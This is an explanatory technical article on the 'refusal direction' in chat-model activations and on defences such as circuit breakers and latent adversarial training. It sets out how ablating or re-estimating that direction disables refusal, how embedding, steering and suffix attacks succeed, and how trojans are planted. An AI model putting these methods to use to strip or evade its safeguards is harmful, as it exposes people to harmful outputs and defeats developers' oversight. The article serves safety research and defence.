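# Refusal and harmfulness directions in language models after adversarial training

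## Background: the refusal direction found in 2024 and what it would mean for it to change

Developers make chat models by fine-tuning language models, that is, training them further, to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Most chat models learn at this stage to refuse requests that their developers consider harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in many openly downloadable chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Removing the direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent, an edit commonly known as abliteration.

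Other researchers have developed training methods that aim to make refusal harder to defeat. The main examples are circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and refusal-feature adversarial training. Most of these methods are forms of adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well under inputs or internal perturbations chosen to make it fail. They all alter the model's internal computations, so they could change the refusal direction and the separate direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers have to measure whether these directions change and whether the change makes refusal harder to remove, and the measurements are easy to misread without some geometry.

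### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. The vector starts as a learned list of numbers for the token, and every layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update back. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the value of the residual stream at a given layer and token. In Llama-3 8B, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 coordinates.

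Much interpretability research rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) summarises it as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. If a vector r of length one points in such a direction, the dot product r·x measures how far an activation x lies along it. A refusal direction is one along which activations lie further for prompts the model refuses than for prompts it answers, and which affects what the model writes.

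The usual way to estimate it is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at one layer and one token position, averages each set and subtracts:

d = (mean on harmful prompts) − (mean on harmless prompts), and r = d / |d|.

The length of d is the distance between the two averages, and r is the direction in which they differ. The calculation needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

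Two interventions then test whether the model uses r. Directional ablation removes the component of an activation along r and leaves everything perpendicular to it untouched:

x' = x − r(r·x).

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + αr.

A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative α away from it. Ablation moves every prompt to the same position along r, whereas steering shifts every prompt by the same amount.

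Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* that harmless prompts may have an average component along r that is well away from zero. In their small early experiments, model performance fell markedly when they set the component to zero, so their version of ablation replaces it with the harmless average. Two studies that both report "ablation" may therefore have used slightly different procedures.

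Studies also use different prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same three formulas to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. The 2024 work contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two contrasts are nearly the same for a well-behaved chat model, but they differ when a model answers harmful requests or refuses harmless ones (over-refusal). Hardened models may over-refuse more.

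### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues previewed their result on 27 April 2024 in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. The full paper covers 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, the team took 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the answer. By that point the model has processed the whole request.

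This gave one candidate direction for every combination of layer and template token. The team chose one per model by testing the candidates on separate validation prompts. Ablating the direction had to suppress refusal and leave behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to induce refusal. The selected layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B and more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. A model's refusal direction is therefore one estimate selected from many. After further training, a different layer or token may give the best candidate, which is one reason to repeat the search in a hardened model instead of reusing the old vector.

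The team ablated the direction at every layer and token, ran each model on the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock phrase such as an apology. The safety score is the share that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labels safe. For Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. The two scores can disagree on individual answers. For example, when the team asked an ablated Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, the model explained that the Earth is round without using a refusal phrase, so the answer counts as safe but not as a refusal.

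In the opposite test, they added the difference in means only at the layer it came from and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, which the models now refused as well. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. They concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

Editing the model's weights can have exactly the same effect as ablating the direction r at every step while the model runs. Every component that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix, and the edit removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along r. The reported cost for a 70-billion-parameter model is under five dollars of computing.

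They compared the edit with other attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfilled, as scored by a judge. The figures below come from 159 requests in HarmBench, another public benchmark, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.

| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
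|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Even in 2024, before anyone had trained a model to resist ablation, refusal could survive it in some conditions. Most of Llama-2's refusals survived the removal of the direction when the model had its default system prompt, which tells it to avoid harmful content. The prompt's wording alone does not explain this, because the ablated Qwen 7B and 14B still fulfilled 75.5% and 78.0% of the requests under the same prompt. Across twelve system prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B fulfilled an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 models respond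 more strongly to system-level instructions, but they do not identify the mechanism.

In the same rows, the same edit to the same model yields an ASR of 22.6% or 79.9%, depending on the set-up. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on rates that are not comparable. A difference between two models tested with the same prompts, judge and attack is stronger evidence than a difference between rates reported in two papers.

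The edit lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics by less than 1% on average. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose mathematics score fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. The only consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where all 13 models dropped by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Negative steering, which subtracts the direction, removed refusal about as well as ablation did but disturbed ordinary behaviour more. On Llama-3 8B's own answers to harmless prompts, ablation raised the prediction loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441. This is probably because subtraction pushes harmless activations, which were already low along r, out of their normal range.

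### How far the finding reaches

Safety fine-tuning seems to have attached refusal to a representation that already existed. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding base models, the general text predictors from which developers had made the chat models. Base models do not refuse, yet their activations aligned with the direction on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones. They therefore caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction might represent something like harm or danger. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) reviews, extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and found it separable from refusal.

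*Minionese* also reviews evidence that many directions, not one, can mediate refusal. This matters less in practice than it might seem for an undefended model, meaning a released chat model before any of the defences is applied. When Coalson and Hong ablated one difference-in-means direction in each of four such models, the other directions did not compensate, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply in all four.

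Ablating the refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, than in ordinary chat models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, applied the method to four reasoning models. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four, but scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5 to 30% in relative terms. Most studies of hardened models use ordinary chat models of around seven or eight billion parameters, where the 2024 result holds most clearly.

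Another experiment in the 2024 paper suggests that ablation matters to defenders even when attackers cannot change the weights. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced activations along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless prompts, while random suffixes of the same length did not. The experiment covered only one adversarial suffix on one small model, but if the pattern is general, training a model to withstand the loss of the direction should also protect it against hostile prompts.

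### What robust training could do to the direction

A hardened model may or may not keep refusing when an attacker ablates the refusal direction, and at least four internal outcomes could explain the result. The direction may persist much as it was. It may move, so that refusal depends on a new direction. Refusal may become spread over several directions. Or the model may still use the old direction while something else in the activations distorts the usual estimate of it, which can be called masking.

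A two-dimensional example is enough to tell them apart. Before training, the harmless prompts average (0, 0) and the harmful prompts average (4, 0). The difference in means is (4, 0), so the refusal direction is the horizontal axis, (1, 0). Training then moves the harmful prompts while the harmless ones stay at the origin. The table gives the cosine between the old direction and the re-estimated direction, which is computed from the hardened model. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are parallel, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular.

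| Outcome | Harmful mean after training | Cosine | After removing the old direction | After removing the re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | (5, 0.5) | 0.995 | gap of 0.5 | no gap |
| Movement | (1, 4) | 0.24 | gap of 4 | no gap |
| Distribution | (4, 0), from equal groups at (4, 2) and (4, −2) | 1 | no gap between means; each group 2 from the harmless point | the same |
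| Masking | (4, 20), with refusal using only the 4 | 0.20 | gap of 20, none of it used for refusal | no gap at this layer; later refusal signals almost intact |

If the refusal direction persists, the representations of harmful prompts have moved slightly further in nearly the same direction. An attacker who reused the old vector would remove nine tenths of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and one who re-estimated it would remove all of it. Unless the model has gained another mechanism for refusing, it is about as vulnerable as before.

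A change in the refusal direction can be mistaken for robustness. The gap between the means is now 4.12, and removing the old direction takes away only the horizontal part, which leaves a gap of 4. A defender who tested the hardened model with the vector from the undefended version would conclude that the defense worked. But the attacker has the hardened model's weights and can use the same two sets of prompts to compute the new difference in means, (1, 4), and removing that direction closes the gap completely.

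In the distributed case, the change doesn't show up in the overall mean. The two groups might be requests about weapons and requests about fraud. Their vertical components cancel, so the mean stays at (4, 0) and the cosine is exactly 1, as if training had changed nothing. But ablation moves the groups to (0, 2) and (0, −2), each still 2 away from the harmless point. Any part of the model that can respond to that distance can still trigger refusal.

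Masking is the reverse of movement. Suppose training or a weight edit adds a shift of 20 along the vertical axis whenever the prompt is harmful, while refusal still depends on the horizontal axis. The difference in means is then (4, 20), which is nearly vertical. Removing this direction closes the gap at the layer where the researcher measured it. But if a later layer writes a new refusal signal of (4, 0), ablating the same direction there removes less than 4% of the signal's horizontal part. An attacker who had the old direction could still use it to disable refusal.

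Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) demonstrated masking in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. They edited a small number of MLP neurons to write large signals perpendicular to the refusal direction on harmful prompts. They froze the rest of the model, so this is a weight edit, not adversarial training. On Llama-3 8B, the edit cut the attack success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. Their threat model assumes that the attacker has no copy of the original model, an assumption that doesn't hold when the original is public. The example above shows why this matters. Even without the original, an attacker who re-estimated and removed directions several times raised the worst-case attack success rate back to 65%.

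### Why the cosine cannot settle the question

Removing the re-estimated direction always leaves the two class means equal, so the table column showing this result is the same in every row. The gap between the means is d, and r is d divided by its length, so removing r from the gap leaves d − r(r·d) = d − d = 0. This holds for any model, hardened or not, at the layer and token where the researcher computed the estimate.

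Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from neural representations, that if two classes have the same mean, no linear predictor of the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train classifiers. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat the constant guess under any of these losses, the means must be equal. The first result follows because a linear predictor's average output on a class equals its output at the class mean, so with a convex loss, replacing every point by its class mean cannot raise the expected loss. If the class means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every point, so it can do no better than a constant guess. In a blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose concluded that removing the difference in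 means is both necessary and sufficient to erase the linearly available information about a two-way distinction.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors with a convex loss, so it does not rule out detection by a hard threshold. In the distributed example, a rule that fires when the vertical coordinate exceeds 1 still catches every prompt in the upper group and none of the harmless prompts at the origin. MLP neurons apply this sort of nonlinearity. Two of them, one responding to positive vertical values and one to negative, would together recover the distance from the origin and so identify the whole harmful class.

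If a model still refuses after a researcher ablates its re-estimated direction, the refusal must depend on something that equalizing this one pair of means does not change. There are three candidates, and they can occur together.

One is difference within the harmful class, as with weapons and fraud above. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in numerical representations of chest X-rays. They erased the presence of a chest tube by equalising the means of images with and without one, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. By analogy, harmful and harmless requests on a single topic could remain separable even when their averages over all topics are the same.

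Another is the rest of the network. The means match at one layer and one token, but the difference between them may point in a different direction elsewhere, even when the ablation runs at every layer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites findings of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component. Muhamed and colleagues distinguish localised refusal, which ablation at any single layer in the critical range nearly destroys, from refusal that is redundant across many layers. They call the redundant kind "distributed", so the word can refer to spread across layers as well as across kinds of request.

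The last is nonlinear readout, as with the pair of neurons.

The cosine between an old and a new direction does not show any of this. Researchers often report it, and it is a reasonable first description. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, uses cosines to test whether different training objectives lead to the same refusal direction. How to interpret a cosine depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so 0.24 is far above chance. But when two directions have a cosine of 0.24, removing one still leaves about 94% of the other's squared length. A low cosine also does not imply that two directions have different functions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for eleven categories of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, but steering with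 any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

A better, causal test is to ablate the old direction in the hardened model, then separately the re-estimated one, and check each time whether the model still refuses. If each ablation disables refusal on its own, the direction has persisted in the sense that matters to an attacker. If only ablating the re-estimated direction does, the direction has moved. If only ablating the old one does, the new estimate has missed a direction that the model still uses. If neither does, refusal depends on something that a single estimate does not capture, and identifying it requires further tests with other prompts, layers, tokens or numbers of directions. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a comparison of defences against abliteration, stress that an attacker can also vary the prompts, layers and tokens, so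 robustness against one estimate may not last.

They also warn that a low harm score alone doesn't show that refusal has survived such a test. Most classifiers give a low harm score to a model that answers harmful requests with gibberish or off-topic text, and also to one that refuses everything. A model's responses are evidence that refusal has survived only if it coherently refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones normally.

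## Mid-2024: circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

The first adversarial training that clearly worked on chat models used hostile prompts. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name and a training method, R2D2. The method trains a model to refuse while an automated search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), keeps finding new adversarial suffixes against it. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2 7B, but the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

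Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) work on activations instead. The hope is that very different attacks must produce similar internal states, so training on those states should also cover unforeseen attacks. Neither method's loss includes the refusal direction, so any change to it is a side effect.

### Representation rerouting

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training and adversarial training teach a model to enter a refusing state but leave intact the states that produce harmful text, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), changes the activations that accompany harmful text so that the model can't continue a harmful answer it has started.

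RR needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with a model that had no safeguards. They discarded examples that closely resembled HarmBench's test requests. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before, including ordinary conversations and a test set for exaggerated refusal.

Llama-3 8B already refused well, which made it harder to elicit the harmful states that RR is supposed to change. The team therefore deleted harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and kept the harmful answers. They also added examples of refusals to the retain set so the model would keep refusing normally.

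Training compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that has small trainable matrices added to its layers. At each step, both copies process a batch from each set. Write a and a' for the original and new activations on harmful text, and b and b' for those on retained text. The loss is:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, a'))

retention loss = |b − b'|

total = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retention loss

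Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3 8B, T was 150 and α was 10, so the rerouting weight fell from 10 to 5 while the retention weight rose from 0 to 5. Training therefore disrupts harmful activations first, then puts increasing weight on preserving the others. The team applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. A full run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

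For a two-dimensional example, suppose the original activation on some harmful text is (3, 4).

| New activation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (8, −6) | 0 | 0 |
| (−8, 6) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | −0.8 | 0 |

If the new activation is (5, 0) halfway through training, and an activation on retained text has moved by 0.3, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 5.25. Once the cosine reaches zero, rerouting that activation further cannot reduce the loss, and only the retention loss remains.

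The cosine doesn't depend on length, so the new activation can be much longer than the old one. Zou and colleagues found that lengths often increased dramatically on harmful text, although the loss doesn't reward this. The loss also doesn't specify where the activation should go. If the horizontal axis were the refusal direction, (8, −6) would lie much further towards refusal than the original and (−8, 6) far on the opposite side, yet both have a loss of zero. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the vectors perpendicular to a given activation span 4,095 dimensions. Zou and colleagues mentioned routing harmful activations onto a refusal direction instead, but left this to future work.

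*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) describes circuit breaking as an attempt to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful examples by scrambling how the model processes them. The loss does not guarantee this. If training rotated every harmful activation by 90 degrees, (3, 4), for example, would become (−4, 3). The cosine between the old and new activations would be zero, but a linear classifier retrained on the new ones could still make all the same distinctions between harmful texts.

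### Steering and embedding attacks on circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench requests and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. Two of the attacks require access to the model's internals. The embedding attack replaces part of the input with optimised vectors that need not correspond to any word. The steering attack estimates a direction at each layer from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then shifts the activations along it. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

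| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with R2D2 | Mistral 7B with RR | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Suffixes found by GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| First words of the answer supplied (prefilling) | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
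| Steering | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average over all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it had trained on, better than RR did, but it was much worse on average across attacks. RR's side effects were small. Llama-3 8B's average score on knowledge and reasoning tests fell from 68.8 to 68.3, and its refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. RR raised Mistral 7B's refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4%, whereas the R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the requests.

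Of the paper's results, the steering result comes closest to testing the refusal direction. Steering was the most effective of the ten conditions against the undefended Llama-3 8B, and RR reduced its success rate from 91.2% to 8.7%. But this drop does not show that refusal survived. Steering may have stopped switching refusal off, or it may have switched refusal off as before and the rerouted activations then ruined the answer. Masking may also have spoiled the estimate of the direction.

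How the team counted refusals makes the second explanation plausible. For ordinary models, they searched for refusal phrases. For circuit-breaker models, they also measured perplexity (how improbable a text is), because these models can produce incoherent text when the breakers activate. The classifier would count such an answer as a failed attack.

The paper also examines activations for a few prompts. In one case, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared Llama-3 8B's activations with and without circuit breakers. From layer 10 onwards, the cosines between them began to change sharply within the supplied opening, before the model had generated anything. On one Mistral 7B prompt, the breakers activated only after generation had started. These examples are consistent with a safeguard that responds mainly to harmful answers as they unfold, but they are too few to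 show how general the pattern is.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, July 2024) reported that the robustness of circuit breakers to embedding attacks was overstated. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original result because experience in other fields suggested that an attacker who can change continuous inputs without limit should always succeed. A better search that used no extra compute raised the attack success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% for Mistral 7B and from 9.6% to 51.7% for Llama-3 8B, both trained with representation rerouting. When they also judged several responses per request, both rates reached 100%.

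The last step gave the attacker more chances per request, so the rates of 57.2% and 51.7% are fairer to compare with the original figures, though they are still several times higher. Schwinn and Geisler also checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand and concluded that the judge had probably not overestimated the ASR.

The same attack also succeeded on every request against three undefended models, so the weakness was not specific to circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues helped with the re-evaluation, and both papers call embedding attacks an unrealistically strong threat for models that users can reach only through a company's service. The threat is realistic for models with public weights. The attack showed that the circuit-breaker models could still produce harmful answers, so RR had made the harmful states harder to reach without removing them. Schwinn and Geisler did not repeat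 the steering attack, and the 8.7% figure may have been similarly optimistic.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training keeps the basic structure of adversarial training but moves the attack inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into two parts. The lower layers, f, turn a prompt x into activations, and the remaining layers, g, turn the activations into an answer. The training problem is:

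min over weights of the sum over examples of [ max over δ with |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Here y is the desired answer, L is the loss on it, δ is a perturbation of the activations and ε is the maximum length of δ. For each batch, the inner search repeatedly moves δ in the direction that increases the loss, to make the desired answer as unlikely as possible, and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε. The outer update then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to make the desired answer likely despite the perturbation.

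This version is untargeted, because the inner search only has to prevent the desired answer, and any other output will do. The main language experiment used Llama-2 7B. The team first fine-tuned it on equal amounts of desirable and undesirable text and planted eight trojans, trigger words that produce a fixed nonsense reply. They then fine-tuned it on desirable text alone while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32, and checked whether it forgot the undesirable text and the trojans.

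The results were mixed. On one of two data sets, LAT made the model forget undesirable text with less damage to desirable text than perturbing the input embeddings did, and on the other the two methods performed about equally. LAT was better at removing trojans on one data set and worse on the other, and in some runs the training entrenched a trojan. LAT's advantage was clearer in image classification. The team did not test jailbreaks. They used internal perturbations as a stand-in for unforeseen inputs, and they say they were not trying to protect models from attackers with access to the activations.

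Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The inner search now looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

attack loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

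The outer update minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped:

defence loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

A further term, calculated without any perturbation, preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.95 and the harmful answer 0.01. The defence loss is then only 0.06, so ordinary training would change the model very little. If the inner search finds a perturbation that shifts these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.60, the loss rises to 3.2. The outer update can then train against a weakness that the unperturbed example did not show.

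For the jailbreak experiments, the team perturbed activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the perturbation's length at each layer. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defence involve different answers. They combined LAT with refusal training and with adversarial training in embedding space, which perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) had developed this embedding-space method in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* as an alternative to R2D2 that needed 299 times less computation. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) later offered a theoretical explanation, based on simplified linear transformers, of why training on such perturbations also helps against hostile text.

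The table gives ASRs in percent for Llama-3 8B, as judged by StrongREJECT, an automated grader.

| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | Refusal training, embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The combined training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. How much of the gain comes from LAT is uncertain, because the Llama-3 8B experiments include no model trained with embedding perturbations but without LAT. The Llama-2 7B experiments include one, and it was already very robust. Adding LAT reduced its ASR from 4.3% to 2.9% for prefilling, from 3.0% to 2.5% for PAIR and from 1.9% to 0.7% for GCG. Only the GCG difference is clearly larger than the variation between training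 runs.

Giving the inner search a target helped. The untargeted version did much worse against prefilling and GCG, and about as well or slightly worse against most other attacks, though it harmed general performance less. An untargeted perturbation can succeed by making the model produce nonsense, while a targeted one has to make it comply, which is closer to what a real attacker wants.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove planted backdoors and unwanted knowledge. In five backdoored models, preference training alone largely failed, but adding LAT made responses to the trigger much safer. The unlearning results were weaker. After repeated retraining on two examples of the removed material, models unlearned without LAT regained an average of 74.7% of their lost performance, compared with 59.9% for those unlearned with it. The researchers concluded that their results supported,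 but did not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

LAT's 6.8% for prefilling is not directly comparable with the 3.3% that Zou and colleagues reported for circuit breakers, because the undefended Llama-3 8B answered 48.8% of requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests and 84.9% in Zou and colleagues' tests. Part of this difference comes from the judge, since Sheshadri and colleagues' figure rose to 72.9% when they switched to HarmBench's classifier. O'Brien and colleagues made a more direct comparison in models they had trained themselves, where the aim was to suppress hazardous biological knowledge. Circuit breaking performed about the same overall with or without LAT, but the combination tended to be more resistant to some prompt-based attacks.

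### What the objectives imply for the refusal direction

In Llama-3 8B, RR probably leaves the refusal direction largely in place. Much of the rerouting acts on harmful answers, which come after the template tokens where researchers usually read the direction. Because the retain set includes refusals, training also penalises any change in the activations that go with refusing a harmful request. If so, the hardened model still refuses through roughly the old direction, and the rerouting is a second safeguard that takes effect if the model begins a harmful answer anyway.

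Ablation would then disable the first safeguard but not the second. The attacked model would stop refusing and start to comply, then produce nonsense. The ASR could therefore be low even if the refusal direction had hardly changed. To test this, researchers have to ablate the direction in a circuit-breaker model and read its output, which they did only later.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's text as well as to the answers in circuit breaker examples that still contained a request. A transformer computes the activations for a request before it has seen the answer, so they are the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. For similar harmful requests, the rerouting loss therefore pushes the activations away from their original values, while the refusals in the retain set hold them there. It is unclear from the loss alone which effect is stronger. The conflict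 matters most for the harmfulness direction, which researchers measure at the last token of the request.

If some rerouting also affects the prompt tokens, the large-norm activations it tends to create could dominate the difference in means and hide the old refusal direction. Mistral 7B is harder to predict than Llama-3 8B because it complied with more than half of the harmful requests before training, and Zou and colleagues did not add the extra refusals to its retain set.

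Rerouting probably doesn't make harmful content harder to detect. Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original Llama-3 8B's activations during answers, and stopped generation whenever the classifier flagged a token as harmful. This reduced the average ASR over five conditions from 32.6% to 9.0%, although the attackers did not try to evade the classifier. Harmful and harmless answers were therefore fairly easy to separate before rerouting. RR moves the harmful activations and keeps the others in place, which seems more likely to widen the gap than to close it.

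LAT is more directly connected to the refusal direction. If a model refuses whenever an activation's component along some direction exceeds a threshold, the shortest perturbation that stops it from refusing points opposite to that direction. The inner search would therefore find the refusal direction without anyone specifying it. The relationship is less exact in a real network because the later layers are not linear.

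Training against this perturbation may still leave the model vulnerable to ablation. Suppose harmless prompts lie at (0, 0), harmful prompts lie at (4, 0), and the model refuses when either coordinate is greater than 2. A perturbation of length 3 can move a harmful prompt to (1, 0), where the model complies. Training could prevent this by moving harmful prompts to (6, 0), because the same perturbation would then move them only to (3, 0), where the model refuses. But ablation removes the whole horizontal component, so it would still move them to (0, 0), where the model complies.

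Training could also move the harmful prompts to (5, 5). No perturbation of length 3 can bring both coordinates down to 2, and ablating the old horizontal direction leaves (0, 5), which the model still refuses. But an attacker who re-estimates the direction finds the diagonal, and ablating it can again move every harmful prompt to (0, 0). Both solutions satisfy the training objective, but ablating the re-estimated direction defeats both. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) later measured how untargeted LAT affects the refusal direction in Llama-2 7B.

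A larger limit on the perturbation would help in this example, because ablating a component of length 4 is a perturbation of length 4. But the component can grow during training, as it did in the move to (6, 0). An attacker can also ablate the direction at every layer and token, including the answer's tokens, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the prompt's tokens at four layers. None of their six jailbreak tests altered the model's activations directly, so we can't tell from the low success rates how the hardened models would respond to ablation.

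## Late 2024: training models to refuse with the refusal direction removed

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests when its refusal direction is ablated. Yu and colleagues posted the method in September 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a damaging perturbation at every step, whereas ReFAT calculates one from two averages. Training against ablation helps against ordinary jailbreaks only if they affect a model in much the same way, so the team first measured how jailbreak prompts change activations.

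### How jailbreak prompts affect the refusal direction

They applied four attacks to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, using Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks, a fixed set of templates that people have written. For each attack, the team kept the jailbreaks that worked and measured how far they had moved the average activation:

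shift = (mean on successful jailbreak prompts) − (mean on the same requests without the jailbreak)

A jailbreak that suppresses refusal should shift activations opposite to the refusal direction, r. The team calculated the cosine between the shift and −r at every layer. For all four attacks and all three models, the average cosine was well above a random baseline.

Yu and colleagues plot the cosines on scales that run to 0.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral and to 0.8 for Gemma. A shift with a cosine of 0.5 has only a quarter of its squared length along the refusal direction, so in Llama-3 and Mistral most of the change that a jailbreak makes lies in other directions. The cosine can't be used to tell which part of the change makes the attack work.

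To find out, the team restored the component along r while the model answered a jailbreak prompt:

x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·h)

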